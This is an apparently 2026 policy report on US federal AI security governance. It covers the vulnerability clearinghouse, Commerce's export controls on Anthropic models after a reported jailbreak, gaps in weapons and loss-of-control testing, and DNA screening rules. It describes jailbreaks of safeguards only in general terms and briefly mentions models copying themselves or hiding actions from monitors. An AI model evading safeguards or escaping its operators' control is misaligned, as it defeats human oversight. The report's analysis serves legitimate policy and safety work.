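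CISA introduced that upgrade, VINCE-NT, on 17 September. It moved ownership and management of the platform to CISA's own disclosure team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation* (2026). CISA therefore tightened its control over the main system for coordinating repairs three months after Trump put Treasury in charge of that work.

The old portal at Carnegie Mellon, the CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability Reporting Form*, still accepts submissions, although it carries a notice that reports to CISA after 17 November should go through the new platform. A researcher who uses the old portal out of habit could therefore reach the university's team without CISA acting on the report.

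The White House has said little about who takes part from outside government. In its announcement, it mentioned open-source partners and infrastructure companies but didn't name them. SC Media expected Anthropic to join, and an official told reporters that the government would use closed models, including Anthropic's Mythos, to look for flaws.

The administration also seems not to have published how many flaws the clearinghouse has confirmed or how many repairs it has sped up. Gazlay said on 28 October that Gold Eagle was preparing to handle hundreds of thousands of cases, with AI sorting them as they came in, but this was a forecast of demand. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, had warned in August that without a baseline, nobody would ever know whether the clearinghouse had helped.

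### One flaw, from discovery to repair

Suppose a regional bank uses an AI model to check the software it depends on, and in March 2027 the model finds a flaw in an open-source program that reads scanned forms. The flaw lets anyone who sends a specially made form take control of the computer that reads it. The bank uses the program for loan applications, and hundreds of hospitals use it for patient records. Two volunteers maintain it in their spare time.

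The bank can report the flaw to Gold Eagle or directly to CISA, but no clearinghouse rule requires it to do either. It could also write to the volunteers, as most people who find flaws do, or use one of several new industry projects, such as IBM and Red Hat's Lightwell, the Linux Foundation's Akrites or Athena, from the security company Chainguard. Treasury and CISA each have a reasonable claim to hear about the flaw early, but both could easily miss it.

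The bank's lawyers may prefer not to tell the government. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some legal risks when they share this kind of information. But National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) notes that the Act's core protections were authorised only until 30 September 2026. Unless Congress has extended them by then, the bank will not have those protections if it shares after that date.

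If the bank does use Gold Eagle, the software should first check whether someone else has reported the same flaw. An analyst then looks through earlier cases and CVE entries, opens a case and puts the bank in touch with the volunteers. Treasury and CISA could both claim this step, since the order tells Treasury's clearinghouse to validate flaws and CISA's disclosure programme already does so, but CISA's team and its contractors would probably do the work.

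Moussouris said in August that the CERT Coordination Center didn't have enough analysts for a programme of this size, and Cybersecurity Dive reported that submissions could wait for weeks or months. CISA has since taken over the platform, which may have helped, but the transfer didn't necessarily add analysts.

Under the order, the clearinghouse then decides how urgent the repair is. Treasury can judge what an attack would do to the bank, but section 2(d) doesn't mention the Department of Health and Human Services, which is responsible for the health sector. CISA deals with both sectors and could rank the flaw itself. If it disagreed with Treasury, Treasury would have the stronger position under the order as the lead agency, even on a flaw that mattered most to hospitals.

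No agency is clearly responsible for writing the patch. The order tells the clearinghouse to "coordinate" repairs, but the two volunteers still have to change the code, test it and check that nothing else broke. Cybersecurity Dive suggests that experts in the clearinghouse could help maintainers with this, but section 2(d) provides no engineers or money to pay for them.

Once the patch is public, attackers can compare the old code with the new and work out what the flaw was. CISA therefore tries to have everyone involved publish at the same time. The bank and the hospitals then have to install the patch before someone builds an exploit.

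The bank should manage this fairly well, since it has security staff and regulators who will ask about it. A veterans' hospital belongs to a federal civilian agency, so CISA could set it a deadline once attackers began to exploit the flaw. But no agency in the clearinghouse can order a private hospital to install the patch. The hospital may not even know it has the program if a supplier built it into a larger product. CISA can offer the hospital tools under section 2(c), but the order assigns nobody to check whether it has installed the patch.

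The worst gaps in this example come after the agencies have found and confirmed the flaw. AI models are making flaws much cheaper to find, and several bodies want to coordinate that work. Most of the remaining work falls to the volunteers and the hospital, who have the least money. In GAO's terms, the early steps overlap and may become duplication. Writing the patch and checking that it has been installed are orphaned tasks.

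### The case for Treasury and the case for CISA

The best argument for having Treasury run the clearinghouse is that large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos, so they were likely to find many flaws before others did. These banks already know Treasury, and they have engineers and money. A patch that a bank pays for can also protect a hospital that uses the same software. Bessent's personal interest helps too. A Treasury secretary can reach the head of a large bank by phone and raise a problem directly with the president.

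TechTarget's *What Trump's AI executive order means for CIOs* (2026) suggests that Treasury's leading role may reflect a focus on protecting the financial sector. However, the order calls for a clearinghouse that serves critical infrastructure generally.

CISA has a stronger case than Treasury on experience. Moussouris said researchers and software makers have decades of trust in the CERT Coordination Center and working relationships with CISA, and that Treasury has "neither the coordination mission nor those relationships". Trust and working relationships matter a great deal in a voluntary system, because a researcher who reports an unrepaired flaw is sharing information that could be used to break into systems, and will want to know who can read it.

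The order requires Treasury to consult several bodies, including the NSA, which also breaks into foreign computers. Section 2(d) doesn't limit how the agencies involved may use the flaws they learn about. The government may have rules on this elsewhere, but a cautious researcher would want to see them before reporting a flaw.

Alex Stamos, the chief security officer at Corridor, would go further than Moussouris. He says Congress gave CISA the job of making people aware of vulnerabilities, and that the government should restaff the agency and rebuild its relationships rather than create something new. He also thinks the private sector is doing well without a clearinghouse. Corridor sells security for AI-written code, so he has some interest in that view, but his point about CISA doesn't depend on it.

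Cybersecurity Dive reports that CISA has lost staff, and that the administration ended an important mechanism for working with industry and froze many of the agency's partnerships with infrastructure operators. Rebuilding those would take time, and the flaws are arriving now. But CISA's weakness is a poor argument for having Treasury lead instead, because Gold Eagle sends its confirmed reports to CISA's disclosure programme. If CISA doesn't have enough analysts, the reports will pile up there whichever department is in charge.

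Neither agency can store the reports completely safely. Moussouris warned that a central collection of unrepaired flaws would be a "juicy target" for hackers. Cybernews' *Treasury, CIA, ODNI, FBI hacked* reports that in November hackers got into some systems at Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, which holds banks' reports of suspicious transactions. There is no sign that they reached Gold Eagle. The same article describes breaches at the CIA and the FBI, so the episode is a better argument for keeping less information in one place than for moving it to another department.

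On balance, CISA should run the clearinghouse and Treasury should bring in the banks. The work already seems to be divided roughly this way. Making the division official would mostly affect funding, because Congress would know which agency needed the analysts, and CISA would no longer depend on Treasury to ask for them.

### The joint statement on cryptography

On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director's office issued a joint statement about flaws in cryptography, which would be much harder to repair. American AI companies had recently disclosed discoveries that affect some of the cryptography now in use, according to The Paypers (2026). Cryptography protects bank transfers, medical records and most other private traffic on the internet. The three offices had assessed the discoveries with the companies and concluded that the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread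 threat, but they didn't identify the affected systems.

The statement is decent evidence that these offices can work together quickly when they need to. They worked with competing companies to examine a sensitive problem and gave the public one answer, even though Trump had replaced the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, with Kirsten Davies, a former cybersecurity chief at Unilever, just weeks earlier. Banks would have found three different assessments from three agencies much harder to use.

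The offices called on government and industry to upgrade their systems faster, but The Paypers notes that they gave no specific timelines or technical requirements. Treasury did not sign the statement, although it lists financial services among the critical sectors. NIST, which writes the government's cryptographic standards, did not sign either. Both may well have helped without signing, but the statement doesn't make clear which agency a bank should ask about replacing its encryption.

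It builds on Executive Order 14412, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*, which Trump signed in June to speed up the move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist future quantum computers. If the AI companies' discoveries weaken an older method that organisations already plan to replace, they mainly need to replace it sooner, but if the discoveries weaken one of the replacements, organisations may have to change their plans.

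The clearinghouse wasn't built to handle repairs to a widely used encryption method. The volunteers in the earlier example could fix their program by changing a few lines of code, but a weakness in such a method could affect thousands of products at once, and some would need new hardware. Someone would have to decide which systems to change first, make sure the old and new ones could still communicate, and find money for hospitals and local utilities that can't pay for the work themselves.

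## Commerce's export controls on Anthropic in 2026

Trump's June 2026 order set up a testing scheme and a clearinghouse, both voluntary for developers. Ten days after he signed it, on 12 June, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get an export licence before giving any foreign national access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off worldwide, and Fable 5 stayed off for about 18 days. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the controls, and CAISI handled much of the technical work, although the June order gave neither of them a lead role.

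### From release to recall and back

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

On Thursday Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned the White House that people could get around Fable's safeguards. Amazon is an investor in Anthropic, and the administration had asked for its feedback, according to a person familiar with Amazon's discussions. Senior officials then spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, Cai and Haslett (2026) reported in Politico's *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross joined tense calls with Anthropic's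 chief executive, Dario Amodei.

The calls failed, and Commerce's letter arrived at 5:21 pm on Friday. Its restrictions applied to foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

Talks began within days. On 15 June, Willison (2026), in *They screwed us*, relayed a report that the heads of Anthropic's red team and safeguards team were meeting Commerce officials that day. On 26 June, Commerce allowed a limited set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either Fable 5 or Mythos 5, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

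The terms are known mainly from Anthropic's announcement. The company trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, and said the classifier blocked the technique Amazon had found in over 99 percent of cases. The classifier also raised more false alarms for Fable's users during ordinary coding. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It did not specify which of these promises Commerce had required.

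Anthropic also wrote on 30 June that it was still coordinating with the government to expand access to Mythos 5. Commerce had just withdrawn the licence requirement, so the company was apparently seeking the government's agreement even though the law no longer required it.

### What the letter required

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS privately notify one company that it now needs a licence to export something. The requirement applies immediately, without the public comment period that a new rule usually needs. Just Security notes that Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. But *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) says this was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

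Lutnick signed the letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June. It cites two provisions, and neither fits perfectly. One, in the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other is a regulation on military-intelligence uses in specified countries, including China and Russia. But as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out, the letter restricted people from every foreign country and did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would help.

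The letter could cover a foreign engineer in San Francisco because of the "deemed exports" rule. Under that rule, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States is exporting it to that person's home country. Model weights fit the rule well because anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

It is much less clear that a company releases its technology by answering a user's questions. The user sees the answer but not the weights or source code. BIS has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules, and in 2016 it said that potential access to technology is not a release. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend the rules to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the rules already clearly covered it.

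Commerce has two possible replies. The first is that someone could use a model's answers to train a copy, so access might eventually give away the technology itself. The Harvard essay answers this by comparing models to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from the version of a program that a computer runs, but the rules do not treat giving a foreign national that version as a deemed export.

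The other reply is that some answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, are themselves controlled technology. Rozenshtein finds this arguable, but the argument would support a ban on all foreign access only if Anthropic's filters could not stop those answers. The letter also controlled the models themselves and did not mention particular outputs.

Commerce had a good case for controlling the weights but a weak one for cutting off ordinary users. On 23 June, a company called Legion Legaltech sued over the controls. Commerce withdrew them a week later, apparently before any court had ruled on whether access to a model counts as an export.

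### Why the government acted

The best-supported explanation is that officials wanted stronger safeguards on Fable 5. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, said the government had asked Anthropic to fix a jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. He said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic disputed its severity but agreed that a jailbreak was the issue. The controls ended after the company built a safeguard against that technique.

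Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the letter, described the flaws the model had found as minor and already known. Anthropic's later account added that in one case the model had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic tested other models and reported that all of them, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. If this is right, the jailbreak gave attackers very little. But Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked Mythos's full hacking abilities. Outsiders cannot resolve this disagreement without Amazon's report or the government's own tests.

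Suspicion of China may also have contributed to the controls. A person familiar with the matter said officials suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, according to *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026). Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this in their talks about the jailbreak and the controls. The claim rests on one unnamed person, but it fits a demand that WIRED reportedly described. According to *How the US vs. Anthropic Standoff on Claude Fable Will End*, by 18 June the White House wanted a full list of the roughly 50 to 150 organisations with access to Mythos, along with safeguards that were close to "jailbreak-proof". Anthropic believes that no developer can build such safeguards, so the government seems to have settled for less.

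Another explanation is that Anthropic had refused to give the government unrestricted access to its models. This probably confuses the controls with an earlier dispute, in which Anthropic and the Pentagon could not agree on using the models for autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth encouraged the confusion by celebrating the controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company. Bad feeling from that dispute may well have made officials less patient, though Sacks denied any connection. But there is little evidence that government access was the issue in June. Anthropic had let the government test Fable's safeguards before the launch, and its new promise of earlier access covers testing, not unrestricted use.

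### Who decided

Commerce stopped the release in an afternoon, which Treasury, the NSA and CISA could not have done under the June order. The deadline for their voluntary scheme was still seven weeks away. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that the controls had not gone through an interagency review and did not have to. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary export licence applications, but an "is informed" letter does not need their formal approval, S&P Global (2026) reported.

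Bessent was the administration's contact when Amazon raised its concerns, and he met Cairncross and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles that Friday morning to discuss what to do. They had tried persuasion, and Commerce had the legal power to go further, so it would still be misleading to say that Commerce overruled the agencies in charge. An agency that can compel developers can therefore outweigh the lead agencies, but it can also act for them when a developer won't cooperate.

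| Body | Role in testing under the June order | Reported part in the Fable episode |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | Helps build the benchmark and the scheme | Heard Amazon's concerns; pressed Anthropic |
| NSA | Decides which models are covered | None in the main accounts |
| CISA | Helps build the benchmark and the scheme | None in the main accounts |
| National Cyber Director | Consulted | Pressed Anthropic; held technical meetings |
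| CAISI, within NIST | NIST consulted on the process | Held technical meetings; tested old and new safeguards |
| BIS | None | Imposed and lifted the licence requirement |

CAISI's role is the hardest to interpret. Chris Fall, who ran the centre until resigning in July, held technical meetings in Washington while Lutnick discussed access to advanced models at the G7 summit in France, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Cairncross also held technical meetings. By then he and Bessent were clashing over the response, because Cairncross thought Treasury had become too involved and Bessent's side thought Cairncross lacked urgency.

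When members of Congress asked Kessler whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that assessment was handled elsewhere in Commerce and named CAISI. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both its old and its new safeguards and agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". If both accounts are right, Commerce banned foreign access to a model whose safeguards its own experts rated highly. CAISI may have formed that view only during the talks, or its experts may have thought that even very good safeguards were not enough for this model. CAISI's findings are not public, and Anthropic has an interest in quoting the favourable part.

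The commentator thezvi claimed in *The Once And Future Fable #4* that the shutdown also ended the NSA's access to Mythos. This is plausible because Anthropic disabled the model for all users, but it comes from only one commentator. An interagency review would have given the NSA's parent department a chance to object.

### Whose agreement a developer needed

Over ten weeks, Anthropic had worked on the approach behind the June order with Treasury, Commerce, several national security agencies, and the offices of the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser. Anthropic also says the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards before launch. The newsletter aicentral adds in *Investor and Informant*, without giving a source, that Anthropic notified the government of the launch several times and heard no objection.

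None of this protected the release, because no office that Anthropic dealt with could promise that another would not intervene. A developer reading the June order would have concluded that it needed nobody's permission and that the NSA's opinion mattered most. The safest course for the company behind Heron, the imaginary model in the earlier example, would be to get written confirmation from BIS that it planned no licence requirement. But BIS relies on CAISI for its assessments and would presumably listen to the White House, so it might soon change even a sincere answer.

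Commerce could reduce this uncertainty by publishing what kind of jailbreak would lead to controls. Anthropic has proposed a starting point with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. They would score a jailbreak by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how hard it is to find. The companies would benefit from a lenient scale, so the government should set the threshold for action itself.

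### Industry's response and the continuing threat

Several cybersecurity leaders signed a letter asking the government to reverse the controls, according to eWeek's *Fable 5 Shutdown Sparks Clash Between Anthropic, Washington, and Cybersecurity Experts*. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, told Politico there was a "real need for a formal process" to replace one-off licences. But companies were nervous about pressing the White House for answers in case it put controls on them too. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), relaying Politico's reporting, quotes an adviser to the large developers as saying they were "walking on eggshells". The public criticism is therefore a poor measure of how worried companies were.

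The government was also choosing the first users of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported extensive safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

The controls also worked against the administration's plans to sell AI abroad. Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) describes a programme Trump created in July 2025 to offer allies complete packages of American chips, models and software. Foreign governments have less reason to buy such a package if Commerce can suddenly cut off the model. At the G7 summit, the administration reportedly refused to exempt allies.

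The R Street Institute argues that export controls work only with physical chokepoints, because inspectors track goods by serial number. This is a good objection to controls on weights people have already downloaded, but it applies poorly to Fable 5, which ran on servers Anthropic could control. The company had disabled both models by midnight.

A bigger weakness is that export law concerns foreigners, while an American criminal can misuse a model just as easily. Commerce's letter protected against domestic misuse only because Anthropic could not tell its American users from its foreign ones. A developer that verified nationality could have kept selling the same flawed model to every American customer.

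Kessler nevertheless made clear in July that Commerce might use the power again. He told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the process in the June order. His remark supports the critics who call the scheme a licensing system in practice. Anthropic's case is a poor example for his warning, however, because the agencies had not yet set up a process for the company to follow.

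Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies instead of paying for more enforcement. Kessler expected the government to write more rules on frontier models but doubted that more regulation meant more security. In October the president's Super Intelligence Force commissioned a report covering "model control and accountability", according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026).

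BIS was at the hearing to request an increase in its enforcement funding from $122 million to $301 million, mostly for work unrelated to AI models. CAISI, which Kessler had just named as the source of the technical judgement, had less than a tenth as much funding as BIS already had for enforcement.

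## Testing for risks other than hacking

The testing scheme in the June 2026 order covers only what section 3 of the Federal Register text calls "advanced cyber capabilities". The order would give the NSA director no basis for designating a model that could guide a novice through making a nerve agent but was poor at hacking.

The scheme that the agencies finished in August may cover more than hacking, since it reportedly applies to models that pose a "national security risk", which could include help with weapons. But the order didn't tell anyone to build a test for weapons risks, and it doesn't name the Energy Department or the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). Government testing for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons risks is based on other documents, and any testing of whether a model could escape its operators' control would be too.

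### Biological and chemical weapons

CAISI has the clearest assignment. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 put it in charge of evaluating frontier models for national security risks, working with developers and with agencies that have expertise in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. A month earlier, Lutnick had listed biological threats and chemical weapons among the centre's priorities. However, the plan only recommends policies, and it gave CAISI no money and no power over developers.

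It is hard to tell how much biological testing CAISI has done, because NIST did not break down its May 2026 count of evaluations by risk. CAISI's public findings on Chinese models dealt mainly with other subjects.

The public evidence on chemistry is better. On 28 October 2026 Scale AI released DualChem, a chemistry test it built with CAISI. Most earlier tests used openly harmful questions, which a model can learn to refuse. DualChem's questions are ambiguous, because the same chemical process could make something useful or something dangerous. FedScoop reported that Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which typically answered around half of the questions correctly, and that the best answered about 67 percent correctly.

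The models usually answered questions even when they identified a possible harmful use, which is more worrying than their accuracy. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, expected the models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. The finding is useful for assessing safeguards, but it doesn't establish that a novice could make a weapon, which also takes materials, equipment and practical skill.

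The health and homeland security agencies mostly play supporting roles. Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health, which is part of HHS, can contribute through the TRAINS Taskforce. CAISI was still using the taskforce in May 2026 to get comments from evaluators across government. Under the 2024 national security memorandum, Energy, Homeland Security and the AI Safety Institute were also supposed to plan classified tests for chemical and biological threats, but that assignment lapsed with the memorandum.

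In July 2026 the administration issued a policy that stops federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that make a pathogen or other biological agent more dangerous. Under the policy, OSTP will convene an interagency group to monitor developments where AI and biology meet, according to Nextgov/FCW's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). Monitoring a field of research is different from testing whether a particular chatbot would help someone misuse it. The policy does not cover most purely computational research, even if scientists use it to design new biological agents, but it applies once they propose to make one.

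### The stalled rules on synthetic DNA

A model's advice about pathogens is more dangerous if the user can also order the DNA. Companies make DNA from sequences that customers send as text files, and many screen these orders. They compare each sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and check who the customer is and what the DNA is for. This screening could stop someone who got past a model's safeguards.

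The federal rules on screening began with Biden's 2023 AI order. The White House science office (OSTP) followed it with the *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* in April 2024. Researchers with federal life sciences funding would have to buy synthetic DNA, and benchtop machines that make it, only from companies that followed the framework. Parts of the framework were due to take effect on 26 April 2025, according to the Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*.

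Trump had revoked the AI order by then. On 5 May 2025, nine days after the framework's start date, he signed Executive Order 14292 on the safety of biological research. It gave OSTP 90 days, until 3 August 2025, to revise or replace the framework, and 120 days to do the same for the policy on dual-use research.

OSTP missed the first deadline by 15 months. In June 2026 Senator Ossoff's office (2026) asked OSTP for a status report, noting that more than 400 days had passed since the order. A month later, according to Legis1 (2026), the Congressional Research Service still could not determine whether OSTP had finished either task. The gain-of-function policy, which HHS presented as fulfilling Trump's order, came out that July. The White House issued the screening policy on 5 November.

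It is hard to say which rules applied in the meantime. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) says the May 2025 order countermanded the funding requirements, but Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, treated the framework as still in force that October. A notice on an HHS website, ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, said agencies would revise or replace the framework, which doesn't settle the question. An instruction to replace a rule does not by itself repeal it, so Ram may be formally right, but funding agencies had little reason to enforce requirements that the president had told OSTP to rewrite.

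Suppliers therefore depended largely on each other's good behaviour. Many belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group with a common screening protocol. Jason Gammack, an executive at a DNA company, called this arrangement "largely an honor system" (Gammack, in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*). He pointed out that a supplier that skips screening may take business from one that screens properly.

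The uncertainty mattered most in October 2026. The framework had told suppliers to check sequences in stretches of 200 nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code, and the Center for Health Security listed changes due to take effect on 13 October. Ram explained that suppliers would then have to catch sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they don't resemble anything on a government list. This requirement is a sensible response to AI tools that can redesign a sequence while keeping its harmful function. But by 2 October the government had not issued the guidance it had promised, and a supplier that had prepared anyway would have seen the framework replaced 23 days after the change.

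The new policy is much stricter than the old framework, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*. Approved suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with software that NIST has verified. They must also verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop synthesisers may run only jobs that a verified screening system has authorised, apart from limited offline use. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding at once and be barred from it for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, about 29 months after Trump asked for it.

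*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that several biosecurity experts welcomed the policy with reservations in comments to *Science*. Kevin Esvelt of MIT warned that someone could buy many pieces shorter than 50 nucleotides from different suppliers and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the policy doesn't cover the many benchtop machines that laboratories already own. The policy also covers only buyers with federal funding. Bills in both houses of Congress would extend screening to the rest of the market, and in June OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed an open letter asking lawmakers to make it compulsory.

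NIST, CAISI's parent agency, must do most of the work to make the policy succeed. It must write the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences and attack the screening systems to find their weaknesses, all "subject to the availability of funding". Drew Endy of Stanford said NIST had a lot to do in a short time and might not get the money. NIST therefore has a second large biosecurity task without a matching budget.

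Trump could have avoided much of the confusion by adding a sentence to the 2025 order on whether the old framework applied until OSTP replaced it. Because he didn't, OSTP's delay affected every supplier trying to work out its legal duties.

### Nuclear weapons

The Energy Department designs nuclear weapons, so it is the obvious agency to test whether a model could help someone build one. Its legal position is also firmer than CAISI's on biology. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 restricts information about the design of nuclear weapons, even when a private person comes up with it. A company therefore can't simply hire a retired weapons designer to write hard questions and grade the answers.

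The Department of Energy's specific assignment to test AI models ended when the 2024 memorandum was replaced, but the department can continue testing under its own statutes and through the partnerships in the replacement. Under the Action Plan, CAISI is also expected to work with agencies that have nuclear expertise.

The department's best-known work is with Anthropic. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the department that maintains the nuclear arsenal, began testing Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it and the agency had built a classifier to separate worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. The classifier was 96 percent accurate in preliminary tests, and Anthropic planned to share the approach with other developers through an industry group.

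This is a good example of cooperation, since the government knew which questions were dangerous and the company knew how to build the filter. But the filter's accuracy doesn't show how much information the model could have given a weapons builder without it. It is also unclear whether the administration's disputes with Anthropic in 2026 ended the work, or how far the Energy Department has tested other companies' models.

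### Models that escape their operators' control

Loss of control means a model acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot easily stop it. It might copy itself to another computer or hide its actions from the people monitoring it. The 2023 order and the reporting rule proposed under it both addressed this risk, but Trump revoked the order and Commerce never finished the rule.

No public document seems to have assigned testing for loss of control to anyone since. Lutnick's 2025 list and the June order both omit it. The Action Plan does call for research into controlling AI systems, led by the Pentagon's research agency with CAISI's help, but that research is meant to develop better methods, not to test models before their release. CAISI could argue that loss of control is one of the "demonstrable risks" Lutnick asked it to study, since his list gave only examples.

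In 2024 CAISI also measured how well new models from Anthropic and OpenAI could write software and help develop AI, skills that a model might use to escape. Its hijacking test on DeepSeek's models is less relevant because it measured whether an outsider could take over the agent, and a model that resists hijacking could still pursue something its operators never wanted.

The joint practices of October 2026 cover what companies should do after an agent breaks its operator's controls, but they don't make any agency responsible for finding out in advance which models are likely to do so.

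### Whether private testing is enough

Developers and outside evaluators already test for many of these dangers. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, reviewed the chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, including the parts Anthropic had removed from the public version. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, SecureBio called the review the first of its kind. Many of the best biologists work outside government, and CAISI would gain little by repeating their tests.

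An outside reviewer usually needs the developer's permission, and the developer can choose a different reviewer next time. Private testing also hasn't made the safeguards reliable. *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, November 2026) reported that federal investigators had developed detailed attack plans with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok.

The government's main advantage over private evaluators is classified knowledge, which is close to essential for assessing nuclear weapons risks. For biological and chemical weapons, intelligence agencies may know where real groups have got stuck, so testers could check whether a model supplies the missing step. Without that intelligence, a private evaluator might spend months on a step that no attacker finds difficult. CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified environments, which would let it use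 this kind of information.

Classified knowledge probably helps less in testing for loss of control, because anyone with enough access to a model can observe whether it follows instructions. The government could still give competing companies' models the same test and keep the questions out of the models' training data. CAISI is well placed to do this through its agreements with developers.

### How well each risk is covered

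| Risk | Assigned agency | Legal basis | Known activity in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | CAISI, with help from HHS and Homeland Security | NIST's general powers and voluntary agreements; assigned by the Action Plan and Lutnick's statement | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026, with no public breakdown by risk |
| Chemical weapons | CAISI, with help from other agencies | Same as for biological weapons | DualChem, built with Scale AI |
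| Nuclear weapons | Energy Department; CAISI leads the wider evaluations | Atomic Energy Act and Energy's other statutes; the 2024 testing assignment ended in June 2026 | Classifier built with Anthropic |
| Loss of control | None named | No specific assignment; NIST's general powers would allow testing | No announced federal testing programme |

Testing for nuclear risks is the best covered of the four, since the Department of Energy has the expertise and has already worked with a developer. Its coverage is still limited, because the department has not announced similar work with other developers. CAISI is clearly assigned to test for biological and chemical weapons risks, but both areas are thinly staffed because its $10 million budget must also pay for its work on hacking and foreign models. No agency is currently assigned to test for loss of control.

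A study for the president's Super Intelligence Force might help to change that. The force has asked the president's outside science advisers to examine cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability", according to RedState (2026). Chemical weapons would fit under dual-use applications, and nuclear weapons might. "Model control" could mean keeping a model under its operators' control or deciding who may use it, which was the government's main concern with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. If the advisers consider only who may use a model, they could finish the study without recommending an agency to test for loss of control.

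## The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate the government's work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and its three vice chairs come from the Defense Department, the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office. None of the four leaders comes from Commerce, Treasury or Homeland Security, which are responsible for CAISI, the vulnerability clearinghouse and CISA.

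By early December the force had warned AI companies to report incidents, commissioned a study, and agreed on deadlines with the six companies that signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on safety controls. It had not publicly settled any of the disputes between agencies.

### An announcement and a charter

Trump announced the force on Truth Social. It reports to him and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. He also wanted it to deal with consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and industry on the government's behalf.

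In September, Trump promised an AI force modelled on the Space Force, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). Congress created the Space Force by statute, as a branch of the military with its own budget and personnel. The new force is a committee whose four leaders already have other leadership jobs.

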